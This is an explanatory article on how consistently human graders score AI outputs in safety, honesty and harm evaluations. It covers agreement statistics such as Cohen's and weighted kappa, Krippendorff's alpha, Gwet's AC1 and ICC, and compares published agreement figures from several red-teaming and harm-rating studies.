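# How Consistently Human Graders Give Partial Credit in AI Safety, Honesty and Harm Evaluations

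## Partial credit and the measurement of agreement between graders

Developers and outside researchers evaluate AI systems partly by asking people, called graders, raters, annotators or labellers, to read and score the systems' answers. A program can mark questions that have checkable answers, but deciding whether an answer is harmful, honest or safe usually takes judgment. Often the answer is a matter of degree, since a reply may refuse the dangerous half of a request and help with the rest, or state a true fact in a way that misleads. Many evaluations therefore let graders give partial credit, meaning a score between none and full. Graders work from a rubric, a list of written criteria that they judge separately.

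Two graders using the same rubric can score the same answer differently. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different graders give the same answers the same scores. Intra-rater reliability is the extent to which one grader gives an answer the same score when grading it again. Researchers apply the same reliability formulas to AI judges, which are language models that score answers in place of a person. Agreement between a person and an AI judge is a different quantity from agreement between people, even though the two look identical in a table.

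In red teaming, people deliberately try to get harmful output from a model to find its weaknesses, and graders decide which attempts succeeded and how badly the model failed. If the graders disagree, the published failure rate depends on who did the grading. Human judgments also affect how models are trained. A reward model learns from them to score answers, and developers use its scores to train another model to produce answers that score well. Disagreement in the original judgments therefore carries over into the training signal.

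### The forms partial credit takes

The simplest form of partial credit is one overall score on a scale. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) used 726 prompts that 26 professional red teamers had written to elicit harmful replies from models. Graders rated each reply from 1, "not at all harmful", to 5, "extremely harmful". Each level had a short description, and level 3 meant noticeable but manageable harm. StrongREJECT, a benchmark of attempts to get models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse, also uses 1-to-5 ratings. A grader who gives a 3 on such a scale judges the reply as a whole and does not record which features led to the score.

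A single criterion can also allow partial credit, through a middle grade such as "partially met". In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubric scoring with preference judgments, human graders could award part of the points on a single line of the rubric. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of search results rather than safety, let graders answer "Either" instead of yes or no on two of its four questions, and counted that answer as half a grade. It instructed graders to choose "Either" when a document fell between two adjacent grades. Many rubrics are less explicit, so a middle grade can mean either that the answer half satisfies the criterion or that the grader cannot decide whether the answer satisfies it. Graders who interpret the middle grade differently will give different scores even when they judge the answer the same way.

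A weighted sum of yes/no criteria produces partial credit with no middle grade at all. Each criterion carries points, the grader decides only whether the answer meets it, and arithmetic does the rest. HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, works this way. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, borrowed its formula for a test of how well AI agents summarise medical evidence:

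score = max(0, points for criteria met − points for penalties met) / all positive points available

A typical rubric there offers 12 positive points, among them 3 for the right direction of a treatment's effect, 2 for the size of the effect and 1 for reporting harms. Citing an irrelevant source costs 4. An answer that earns 9 points and incurs that penalty scores (9 − 4)/12 = 0.42; without the penalty it would score 0.75. One yes/no disagreement over the penalty thus moves the result by a third of the whole scale, while a disagreement over the harms line moves it by 0.08. (In Gumus's study an AI judge makes most of these decisions, under an instruction to count partial coverage as not met.)

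Two graders can also give the same total for different reasons. If one withholds the 3 points for direction and the other withholds the 2 for size and the 1 for harms, both give 0.75 despite disagreeing on three criteria. An agreement figure for this kind of rubric means little unless readers know whether it compares totals or scores on individual criteria.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

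Suppose graders A and B score the same 100 answers, giving each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows how many answers received each pair of scores.

| | B gives 0 | B gives 0.5 | B gives 1 | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 0** | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| **A gives 0.5** | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| **A gives 1** | 1 | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| **B's total** | 58 | 22 | 20 | 100 |

The graders agree in the 50 + 8 + 13 = 71 cases on the diagonal, so percent agreement is 71%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Grader A gives a 0 to 60% of the answers and grader B to 58%. If they assigned grades independently and at random at those rates, both would give a 0 in 0.60 × 0.58 = 34.8% of cases. The same calculation for the other two grades adds 4.4% and 4.0%, so chance agreement is 43.2%.

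Cohen's kappa takes chance agreement out. With pₒ for observed agreement and pₑ for chance agreement,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

and here κ = (0.71 − 0.432)/(1 − 0.432) = 0.49. The graders achieved about half of the agreement that luck left open to them. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and graders who match less often than chance get a negative value.

Kappa's weak point is its definition of chance, which assumes that graders give scores at random in fixed proportions, though real graders don't score this way. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, reports an objection from other statisticians that nothing justifies assuming guesses would follow graders' actual proportions, and that any standard for how large kappa should be is therefore arbitrary. The other coefficients in this section differ from kappa mainly in how they define chance or what they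 count as a disagreement.

### Credit for near misses

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 0.5 as heavily as one between 0 and 1. In a handbook excerpt on AgreeStat, the statistician Kilem Gwet gives the example of two methods that classify people by body weight. Most researchers would say that "overweight" and "obese" are closer to agreement than "underweight" and "obese", but plain kappa treats both disagreements the same. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) solved this problem. The "partial credit" in the paper's full title refers to credit graders get for nearly agreeing, not credit given to an answer.

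Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a weight w. If o is the observed share of cases in a cell of the table and e is the share that chance would put there, then, summing over all cells,

weighted κ = 1 − Σ(w × o) / Σ(w × e)

In weighted kappa, matching scores have weight 0. Linear weights are 1 for a gap of one grade and 2 for a gap of two; quadratic weights are 1 and 4. In the example, 26 pairs of scores are one grade apart and 3 are two apart, so the observed disagreement with linear weights is 0.26 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.32. The shares expected by chance are 0.332 one grade apart and 0.236 two apart, which give a disagreement of 0.332 + 2 × 0.236 = 0.804. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.32/0.804 = 0.60. With quadratic weights, it is 1 − 0.38/1.276 = 0.70.

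So one set of scores yields 0.49, 0.60 or 0.70. Warrens proves that for three grades the values rise in this order whenever one-grade gaps are more common, relative to chance, than two-grade gaps, which is nearly always true of ordered scales. A paper that reports only the quadratic version is therefore usually reporting the highest of the three. That can be the right choice if near misses do little harm, but choosing weights means deciding which disagreements matter in the particular evaluation. Neither standard set of weights fits an evaluation where only a 1 counts as safe, because confusing 0.5 with 1 is then a serious error and confusing 0 with 0.5 is no error.

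### Cutoffs and the middle grade

Researchers often binarise a graded scale, using a cutoff to divide it into two classes. Ford and colleagues did this when they reported an attack success rate alongside their 1-to-5 ratings, counting whether a model produced any harmful content. The example allows two cutoffs. If the classes are "no credit" and "any credit", the graders agree on 82 answers and kappa is 0.63. If they are "full credit" and "less than full", the graders agree on 86 answers, but kappa falls to 0.56 because full credit is rarer, which raises chance agreement. Warrens shows that linear-weighted kappa is a weighted average of the kappas at the two cutoffs, which is why the example's value of 0.60 lies between them. This average summarises both kappas well here because they are close, but it would do so poorly if graders applied one cutoff much more consistently than the other.

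Agreement can also be calculated for each grade separately, by doubling the number of answers to which both graders gave that grade and dividing by the total number of times the two graders used it. This gives 100/118 = 0.85 for a score of 0, 26/40 = 0.65 for a score of 1, and 16/42 = 0.38 for a score of 0.5. When one grader gives half credit, the other does the same less than four times in ten. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.22 for "0.5 or not 0.5".

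Graders often agree less on the middle grade than on the end grades, because it has two neighbours it can be confused with and they have only one. In one medical table that Warrens reanalyses, two sets of readings sorted 1,734 test results into negative, low positive and high positive. Overall kappa was 0.675, but it was 0.415 for the low-positive category alone, against 0.716 and 0.839 for the outer two. In another of Warrens's tables, on allergic disease, agreement was instead weakest on the most severe category (0.497) and good on the middle one (0.720). An overall coefficient does not show which category has the weakest agreement, which is a reason to publish the full table of scores.

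### Several graders and missing scores

Cohen's kappa handles only two graders. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language research, describes the alternatives for larger groups. Fleiss' kappa calculates the share of grader pairs who agree on each answer, averages those shares, and corrects for chance using the proportion of each grade across all graders. It needs the same number of scores for every answer and ignores the ranking of the grades.

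Krippendorff's alpha approaches the matter from the side of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement that chance would produce. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two grades. If all mismatches count equally, alpha comes out almost identical to kappa; if the distance is the squared gap between scores, it comes out close to quadratic-weighted kappa. Alpha copes with any number of graders and with gaps in the data, which large grading projects nearly always have. The researchers behind *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024) had named Fleiss' kappa in their published plan and then gave it up, since only four of their graders marked each assignment and the grades had an order. They used alpha and Gwet's AC2 instead.

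Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa and replaces the chance term. If q is the number of grades and π the average share of scores that fall in a given grade, then

pₑ = Σ π(1 − π) / (q − 1)

The chance-agreement term in Gwet's AC1 is largest when graders spread their scores evenly across the grades. It shrinks towards zero as the scores concentrate on one grade, whereas the chance term in kappa grows towards one. AC2 is a version of AC1 with weights that count close scores as partial agreement.

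The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from a different tradition, the analysis of variance. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves and not from the graders or from error. James lists six common variants, and two choices separate them. One is whether the figure describes a single grader or the mean of several. The other is whether it demands the same scores or only the same pattern. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) prints the pattern-only version for a single grader on a fixed panel of k:

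ICC = (MSᵢ − MSₑ) / (MSᵢ + (k − 1) MSₑ)

where MSᵢ is the mean square for the items scored and MSₑ the mean square for error. A grader who scores every answer exactly one level more harshly than a colleague does nothing to lower this figure. On a harm scale with a cutoff, the same constant severity could change the failure rate a great deal.

The table below gives each statistic for the 100 answers.

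| Statistic | Number of graders | Credit for near misses | Allows missing scores | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | two | no | no | 71% |
| Cohen's kappa | two | no | no | 0.49 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | two | yes | no | 0.60 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | two | yes | no | 0.70 |
| Fleiss' kappa | any | no | no | 0.49 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all mismatches equal | any | no | yes | 0.49 |
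| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | any | yes | yes | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | any | no | yes | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic | any | yes | yes | 0.78 |
| ICC, single grader | any | yes | yes | 0.70 |

Three of the rows share the value 0.70 because they measure nearly the same thing. Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic-weighted kappa is equivalent to an ICC. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) uses this result to apply methods for one to the other.

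### When nearly all answers get one score

Safety evaluations often produce lopsided scores. A well-defended model refuses most attacks, so most of its replies earn the same harmless grade. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the problem for AI judges, where almost every verdict on a question can be "no", and it affects people's scores in the same way. Take 100 replies that two graders sort into harmless and harmful:

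| | B: harmless | B: harmful | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: harmless** | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| **A: harmful** | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **B's total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The graders agree on 94 of the 100 replies. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.37. The "any credit" split in the first example had lower agreement (82%) but a higher kappa (0.63). If the same six disagreements, three each way, had occurred among 50 harmless and 50 harmful replies, kappa would have been 0.88. AC1 for the lopsided table is 0.93.

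Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990. *AdversaBench* (2026), a red-teaming study with AI judges, points out that attacking a weak model produces an extreme form of it. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, kappa was 0.000 where one of the two human annotators gave every item the same label. When one grader never varies, observed and chance agreement are equal by construction, however often the other grader agrees. On one yes/no question in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, graders answered yes only 11.8% of the time, and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846. Rubrics with penalties are especially prone to this problem because graders rarely have reason to apply a penalty. *Exposía* (2026), on the grading of students' academic writing, found that when graders applied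 a handful of penalties to different texts, alpha could fall below zero even though raw agreement was high.

Kappa can be more informative than AC1 in such cases, as an example from UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching chapter for clinical researchers, shows. In its table, two radiologists each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal, but never the same one. They agree on 95% of the X-rays, yet kappa is −0.03. AC1, calculated from the same counts, is 0.95. Kappa is the better measure here if the goal is to find abnormal X-rays, because the radiologists have no abnormal finding in common. Much the same applies to a red-teaming evaluation, which aims to find rare harmful replies.

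Reporting agreement separately for each grade resolves most of this problem without any theory of chance, because readers can see which grades the graders give consistently. In the table above, agreement is 0.97 for harmless and 0.40 for harmful. For the radiologists, it is 0.97 for normal and 0 for abnormal.

In the human harm ratings from Ford and colleagues, the choice of coefficient determines which model appears to have been graded far more consistently. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, 89% of ratings fell in the lowest grade, alpha was 0.28 and AC2 was 0.96. For Pixtral 12B, the ratings spread over the whole scale, alpha was 0.69 and AC2 was 0.77. Ford and colleagues attribute the gap between alpha and AC2 to disagreements between neighbouring grades, mostly 1 and 2, which the weights in AC2 penalise only lightly.

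However, skew in the grades (the "prevalence effect") does not fully explain low alpha. The lowest grade made up 81% of the ratings for both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Claude. A likely reason is that stock refusals, which are easy to grade consistently, made up 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o and under 2% for Claude. A low alpha on skewed data may therefore reflect real difficulty in grading the answers.

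Even percent agreement needs a definition when there are more than two graders. The paper reports 64% exact agreement for Claude Sonnet 3.5. But with 89% of ratings in one grade, pairs of graders must agree at least about 79% of the time, so the 64% must come from a stricter count. That count may treat refusals as a separate grade, as the paper's charts of disagreement do, or it may require more than two graders to match.

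### Averages of several graders

Many projects collect several scores for each answer and use the mean, because individual slips partly cancel out. If r is the reliability of a single grader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k graders:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single-grader reliability of 0.40 becomes 5 × 0.40/(1 + 4 × 0.40) = 0.77 with five graders. It takes fourteen to reach 0.90.

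Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning. The original ratings have an ICC of 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the mean of 13. Wong and Paritosh then had two new groups rate the same pairs. Single ratings from the two groups agreed with an alpha of 0.574 and means of 13 with an alpha of 0.940, close to the prediction. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the search-result study, shows a similar pattern with fewer graders, with an alpha of 0.571 for one grader and an ICC of 0.802 for the mean of three.

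Both figures in such a pair are correct, but they describe different things, and Wong and Paritosh ask researchers to report both. The higher one applies only if every answer in the dataset has that many scores. If a project double-grades a small sample to estimate reliability and then has one person grade each remaining answer, the scores for those remaining answers have only single-grader reliability, even if averaged scores in the sample are more reliable. The formula also applies only to means. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, which are common where the score is yes or no. A stable mean can also be a score that no grader would give. If half of a large population would always give an answer 0 and the other half would always give it 1, large panels will keep producing a mean of about 0.5.

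### What counts as good agreement

Papers often describe an agreement coefficient with a word. The most common labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), whose paper *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Later scales use different labels or cutoffs. A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but "good" on the statistician Douglas Altman's, which *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* presents alongside it. *AdversaBench* calls the same value "moderate". These labels are conventions, and no experiment established that decisions become safe at 0.61.

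One list of labels also cannot serve every coefficient. In the worked example, the same grades show "moderate" agreement by plain kappa and "substantial" agreement by quadratic-weighted kappa. Warrens also concludes from the algebra that the versions of weighted kappa cannot share one set of thresholds. Sampling error makes the labels even less certain. With only 100 answers, a rough 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.49 runs from 0.33 to 0.65, which covers part of "fair", all of "moderate" and the low end of "substantial".

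How much the graders' disagreement matters depends on how the scores are used. Grader A's mean score over the 100 answers is 0.30 and grader B's is 0.31, so either grader would give nearly the same estimate of a system's average performance. But they disagree on 29 of the answers, so the choice of grader matters much more to someone who wants to remove individual unsafe answers from a training set.

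### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not valid. Agreement statistics detect random error, which varies from grader to grader and shrinks when scores are averaged. An error that all graders share leaves agreement unchanged or even raises it, and adding graders won't remove it. If a rubric leads everyone to score confident prose as honest, the graders will agree well, but they will be measuring confidence instead of honesty.

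On the harm scale of Ford and colleagues, a stock refusal and a helpful, harmless reply both receive a 1. Graders can apply that rule very consistently, and for GPT-4o they did. But as Ford and colleagues warn, the score does not distinguish a model that handles difficult requests well from one that declines them. Fixing this requires changing the scale or recording refusals separately, and a higher alpha would not help.

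Low agreement limits validity, because scores that change with the grader cannot closely reflect the answer being graded. The possible causes James lists include ambiguous material, vague instructions, insufficient training and real differences of perspective. Any of these can produce the same kappa, so kappa alone does not show why graders disagree.

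## Agreement figures for harm and safety judgments

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), published by the AI company Anthropic, was one of the first large studies of red teaming by people, and it measured how much graders agreed on the results. The study collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, who tried to make a chatbot say harmful or offensive things. After each conversation, the crowdworker rated the attack from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). The instructions did not define "harmful", which the researchers considered a complex and subjective concept.

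The researchers then randomly picked 500 attacks on each of two models and had three reviewers rate every conversation on the same scale. Across four raters (the three reviewers and the crowdworker who made the attack), Fleiss' kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers binarised the ratings, counting 3 and 4 as success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. They called this "poor to fair agreement" and noted that an earlier dataset of hostile conversations with chatbots had shown similar agreement.

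The attackers seem to have agreed less with the reviewers than the reviewers did with each other. Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If agreement is 0.49 across all six pairs and 0.55 across the three reviewer pairs, it is about 0.43 across the pairs with an attacker, ignoring small differences in chance agreement. One likely reason is that the attackers were rating their own work and knew what they had been aiming for.

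### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Later figures for agreement between people range from about 0.1 to 1. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) had 17 trained annotators rate 2,904 replies from four models that accept both text and images. Each reply received about 16 ratings on a 1-to-5 harm scale, and Krippendorff's alpha across all replies was 0.799. Ford and colleagues later gave the same prompts to four newer models, with 12 annotators, and published three agreement statistics for all eight models.

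*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) covers harms to disabled people, such as stereotyping, pity and dangerous advice. Its four graders had backgrounds in red teaming or accessibility and, between them, lived experience of several kinds of disability. All four rated how harmful each of 175 prompts was and how severe the harm could be. Two of them then labelled each of the 525 replies from three models as harmful or safe.

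In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge prompts instead of replies for AIMS, a dataset for training safety classifiers. The four options were "Completely Safe", "Uncertain Safe", "Uncertain Harmful" and "Completely Harmful", so the middle two record the grader's doubt rather than a medium amount of harm.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language answered yes/no questions about each reply, including whether it was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

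The other two studies concern particular settings. In *CASTLE*, Jia, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to rate how safely models replied to students whose personality and emotional state could make an ordinary answer risky. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*, Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026) had two people grade 118 test conversations with a chatbot for Westminster City Council's website.

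Every figure in the table below measures agreement between people.

| Study | Year | What graders judged | Scale | Graders per item | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2022 | success of an attack | 0–4 | 4 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.32 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2022 | success of an attack | binarised at 3 | 4 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2022 | success of an attack | binarised at 3 | 3 (no attacker) | Fleiss' kappa | 0.55 |
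| Van Doren and Ford | 2025 | harm in replies, four models | 1–5 | about 16 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 overall, 0.53–0.82 by model |
| Ford and colleagues | 2026 | harm in replies, eight models | 1–5 | about 16 or 12 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.28–0.94 by model |
| Ford and colleagues | 2026 | harm in replies, eight models | 1–5 | about 16 or 12 | Gwet's AC2 | 0.77–0.96 by model |
| Kim and colleagues | 2026 | harmfulness of prompts | 1–5 | 4 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.63 |
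| Kim and colleagues | 2026 | severity of prompts, on three dimensions | 3 levels | 4 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.43–0.56 |
| Kim and colleagues | 2026 | harm in replies | yes/no | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.31 on average (0.10–0.72) |
| Ferrao and colleagues | 2026 | harm in borderline prompts | 4 levels, binarised | about 3 | Cohen's kappa | 0.55 |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | 2026 | refusal, harm, helpfulness and comprehension | yes/no | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.64–1.00 |
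| Jia and colleagues | 2026 | safety of replies to students, on three dimensions | 1–5 | 10 | ICC | 0.82–0.86 |
| Knights and colleagues | 2026 | toxicity of a chatbot's messages | 1–3 | 2 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.97 or more |
| Knights and colleagues | 2026 | harmful content in a chatbot's messages | yes/no | 2 | Krippendorff's alpha | about 0.65 |

The figures in the last column depend on at least six things besides how carefully each team graded, so they don't reliably rank the teams by care.

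### How borderline the items are

People agree more easily about clear cases, so agreement depends on how many clear cases a sample contains. Ferrao and colleagues deliberately left most of them out. They trained a group of classifiers to estimate the probability that a prompt was harmful, and kept only prompts with estimates between 0.35 and 0.65. Their kappa of 0.55 is therefore probably lower than a random sample from the same source would have given. Some of the selected prompts may still have been clear to people, because about 70% were adversarial and a human reader may see through a cover story that a classifier accepts.

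Two of the studies can be compared to examine difficulty, since several other factors are roughly constant between them. Kim's and Anyanwu's teams each had two people label every reply as harmful or not, and both used Cohen's kappa. The share of harmful replies was also similar, at 24% in Kim's disability study and, averaged over models, 19% in Yoruba, 26% in English and 31% in Nigerian Pidgin in Anyanwu's study. Yet Kim's graders disagreed on 27.2% of replies, while Anyanwu's disagreed on 2.5% to 4.7%, depending on the language. At those harm rates, Anyanwu's figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.85 or more for harm alone, compared with Kim's average of 0.31. Skewed scores and the choice of statistic cannot explain a gap that large.

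The material probably explains much of this agreement. Every prompt in Anyanwu's study stated its harmful purpose openly, and the graders had a separate rubric for each category of harm. For dangerous instructions, for example, they checked whether the reply gave steps that someone could act on. Some replies were also easy to grade because the model had not understood the question and merely repeated the prompt or gave an unrelated stock phrase. The model Qwen3 32B understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts and produced harmful replies to 1% of them.

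In Kim's study, 46% of the prompts were ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg, and the harm in the replies was often subtle. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, but kappa was only 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters) and 0.09 for pity. These two values are imprecise because each category had only about 30 replies, but they fit the researchers' view that the graders were applying the same rubric to questions that disabled people themselves dispute. The two studies also used different rubrics and graders, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the replies.

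### Skewed scores

Kim's published totals show how much kappa and AC1 can differ when scores are skewed. The graders agreed that 67 replies were harmful and 315 were safe, and they disagreed on 143. Treating the two graders as interchangeable gives a kappa of 0.30, close to the published average of 0.31. Gwet's AC1 from the same counts is 0.55. A reader who saw only the AC1 might conclude that the disability study had found about as much agreement as AIMS did.

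The council chatbot is a more extreme case. Knights and colleagues asked graders to rate the toxicity of its messages from 1 to 3, and also to flag any risky, harmful or toxic content. These questions overlap heavily, but alpha was at least 0.97 for the first and only about 0.65 for the second. A single disagreement across the 118 conversations could produce the lower figure. If both graders flagged one conversation, only one of them flagged a second, and neither flagged anything else, alpha would be 0.66. Without knowing how many conversations each grader flagged, readers can infer little from an alpha of 0.65 about whether the graders understood the question differently.

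Skew alone does not explain the low alpha for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same is true across the eight models Ford and colleagues tested. The table orders the models by alpha.

| Model | Ratings in the lowest harm grade | Ratings marked as stock refusals | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 63% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | 40% | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
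| Qwen VL Plus | 61% | 31% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 2% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pixtral Large | 45% | 1% | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | under 2% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 13% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | under 1% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

The three models with the most stock refusals have the three highest alphas. GPT-5's ratings are less skewed than GPT-4o's, yet its alpha is far lower. GPT-5 almost never gave a stock refusal, so its graders had to decide whether a substantive reply did any harm. 14% of their ratings were "mildly harmful", compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Newer models that answer part of a difficult request may therefore be harder to grade than older ones that declined. A fall in alpha from one generation to the next does not necessarily mean the graders became less careful.

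### The statistic, and what goes into it

The gap between Anthropic's 0.32 in 2022 and Van Doren and Ford's 0.80 may come partly from the statistics used. Both studies used five-point scales and red-team prompts, but Anthropic reported Fleiss' kappa, which counts near misses as full disagreements, and Van Doren and Ford reported alpha, which can give them partial credit. Pixtral 12B's ratings show how much this could matter because they spread over the whole scale. Graders agreed exactly 46% of the time. If that is the share of matching pairs of ratings, kappa would be just under 0.3, no better than Anthropic's figure. The published alpha for the same ratings is 0.69.

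Pooling replies from different models also raises alpha. The alphas for Van Doren and Ford's four models average 0.71, but alpha for all the replies together is 0.80. When a sample mixes a model that is nearly always harmless with one that is often harmful, the disagreement expected by chance rises, so the same amount of actual disagreement lowers alpha less. An evaluation of several very different models could report high agreement even if graders found it hard to distinguish between replies from the same model.

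Even the same statistic on what appear to be the same ratings can come out differently. Van Doren and Ford published alphas for four models in 2025, and Ford and colleagues published new values for those models in 2026:

| Model | Alpha, 2025 | Alpha, 2026 | Ratings marked as stock refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.936 | 63% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 0.794 | 0.862 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.534 | 0.280 | 13% |
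| Pixtral 12B | 0.689 | 0.691 | 2% |

Both papers report 47,408 ratings and the same share of each model's ratings above the lowest grade. The calculation of alpha must therefore have changed, most likely in how it treats refusals. An analyst can count a stock refusal either as a 1 or as a separate grade. Alpha hardly changed for Pixtral 12B, which has few refusals, but it did change for the three models that have more.

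For Claude Sonnet 3.5, more than half of the disagreements in the 2025 analysis were about whether a reply was a refusal or a harmless answer. These disagreements don't affect the harm score, which is 1 either way. Van Doren and Ford attribute Claude's low alpha to a high rate of refusals, but the later counts don't support this, because GPT-4o refused far more often and had the highest alpha. Claude's replies may instead have been harder to classify, for instance if they declined a request and then discussed it.

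Differences in strictness can lower alpha too. In Kim and colleagues' ratings of prompts, one grader's median score was 2 and another's was 4 on the same five-point scale. The graders nevertheless ranked the twelve categories of harm in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Category averages hide disagreements about single prompts, so the graders agreed less than 0.99 suggests. But their different use of the scale must also have lowered alpha, which was only 0.63. It would not have lowered a pattern-only ICC.

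### Experts and crowdworkers

Expert graders do not reliably agree more than other graders. Kim's graders knew the subject well, but their average kappa on replies was 0.31, below the 0.55 that Anthropic's reviewers reached on a binarised scale. Jia's ten experts, though, have some of the highest figures in the table. The experts in these two studies judged very different things, so neither result shows much about how expertise affects agreement.

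Expertise should matter most when a grader can't recognize the harm without it. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers knew enough to evaluate replies about building bombs or making methamphetamine. Graders without that knowledge may have to judge by tone or by how detailed the instructions look. Crowdworkers relying on those cues could agree closely and still be wrong. Experts who examine the chemistry might disagree about whether the instructions would work. Researchers would need to give both groups the same replies to measure the effect of expertise, and no two rows in the table offer that comparison.

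### Single scores and averages

The ICCs from Jia and colleagues are 0.86 for detecting risk, 0.82 for empathy and 0.84 for fit with the student. Their table of results labels these values only "ICC", so they could describe either one expert or the mean of all ten. If they describe the mean, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a single-expert reliability between 0.31 and 0.38. In that case, one of Jia's experts would be less reliable than one of Van Doren and Ford's annotators, although the published figures seem to show the reverse.

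The number of graders does not have this effect on kappa or alpha. Van Doren and Ford collected about 16 ratings per reply, but their alpha still describes how well individual ratings match. If alpha approximates the reliability of a single grader, the mean of 16 ratings has a reliability of about 0.95 even for Claude Sonnet 3.5, where alpha was 0.53. The study's average harm scores would then be fairly stable, at least if the organisers recruited similar annotators again.

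### Ratings that researchers leave out

Agreement also depends on which ratings researchers keep. Anthropic's kappa was higher without the attackers' ratings. Van Doren and Ford excluded ratings people gave to replies to their own prompts, so that conflict of interest doesn't affect their figures. Both choices are reasonable, but a study that includes self-ratings will tend to report lower agreement.

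Ferrao and colleagues kept 1,724 ratings after filtering for quality. Removing careless ratings makes an agreement figure a better guide to how attentive graders judge. However, if a filter removes people because they differ from the majority, it necessarily raises agreement. The filtered figure is also weak evidence of how well a new group of graders would agree before anyone had checked their work. It is based on a fairly small sample, since only 225 of the 1,275 prompts had more than one rating.

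A minimum standard can have a similar effect. Anyanwu and colleagues required a kappa of at least 0.60, and their published values start at 0.64. Such a rule encourages researchers to write clear guidelines, but a grading exercise with a lower result would not have met the study's own conditions. At the top of the range, graders agreed perfectly on which replies were refusals, but software had already flagged likely refusals by searching for phrases such as "cannot assist". The graders were confirming the same suggestion, which is easier than reaching the same answer independently.

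Disputed items can also drop out of the final results. In Kim's study, 17.5% of the replies were harmful, counting only those on which both graders agreed. A fifth person then decided the 143 disputed cases and called 57 of them harmful, raising the rate to 23.6%. Disputed replies are more often harmful than those graders agree on, so a benchmark that discards them would make the models look safer.

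### Which figures can be compared

Two agreement figures are easiest to compare when they come from the same study and differ in only one respect. Figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same kind of item, scale and statistic and had a similar share of harmful cases. Few pairs in the table meet that standard.

| Pair of figures | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
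| Ganguli and colleagues: 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 binarised | Yes | The ratings are the same and only the cutoff differs. |
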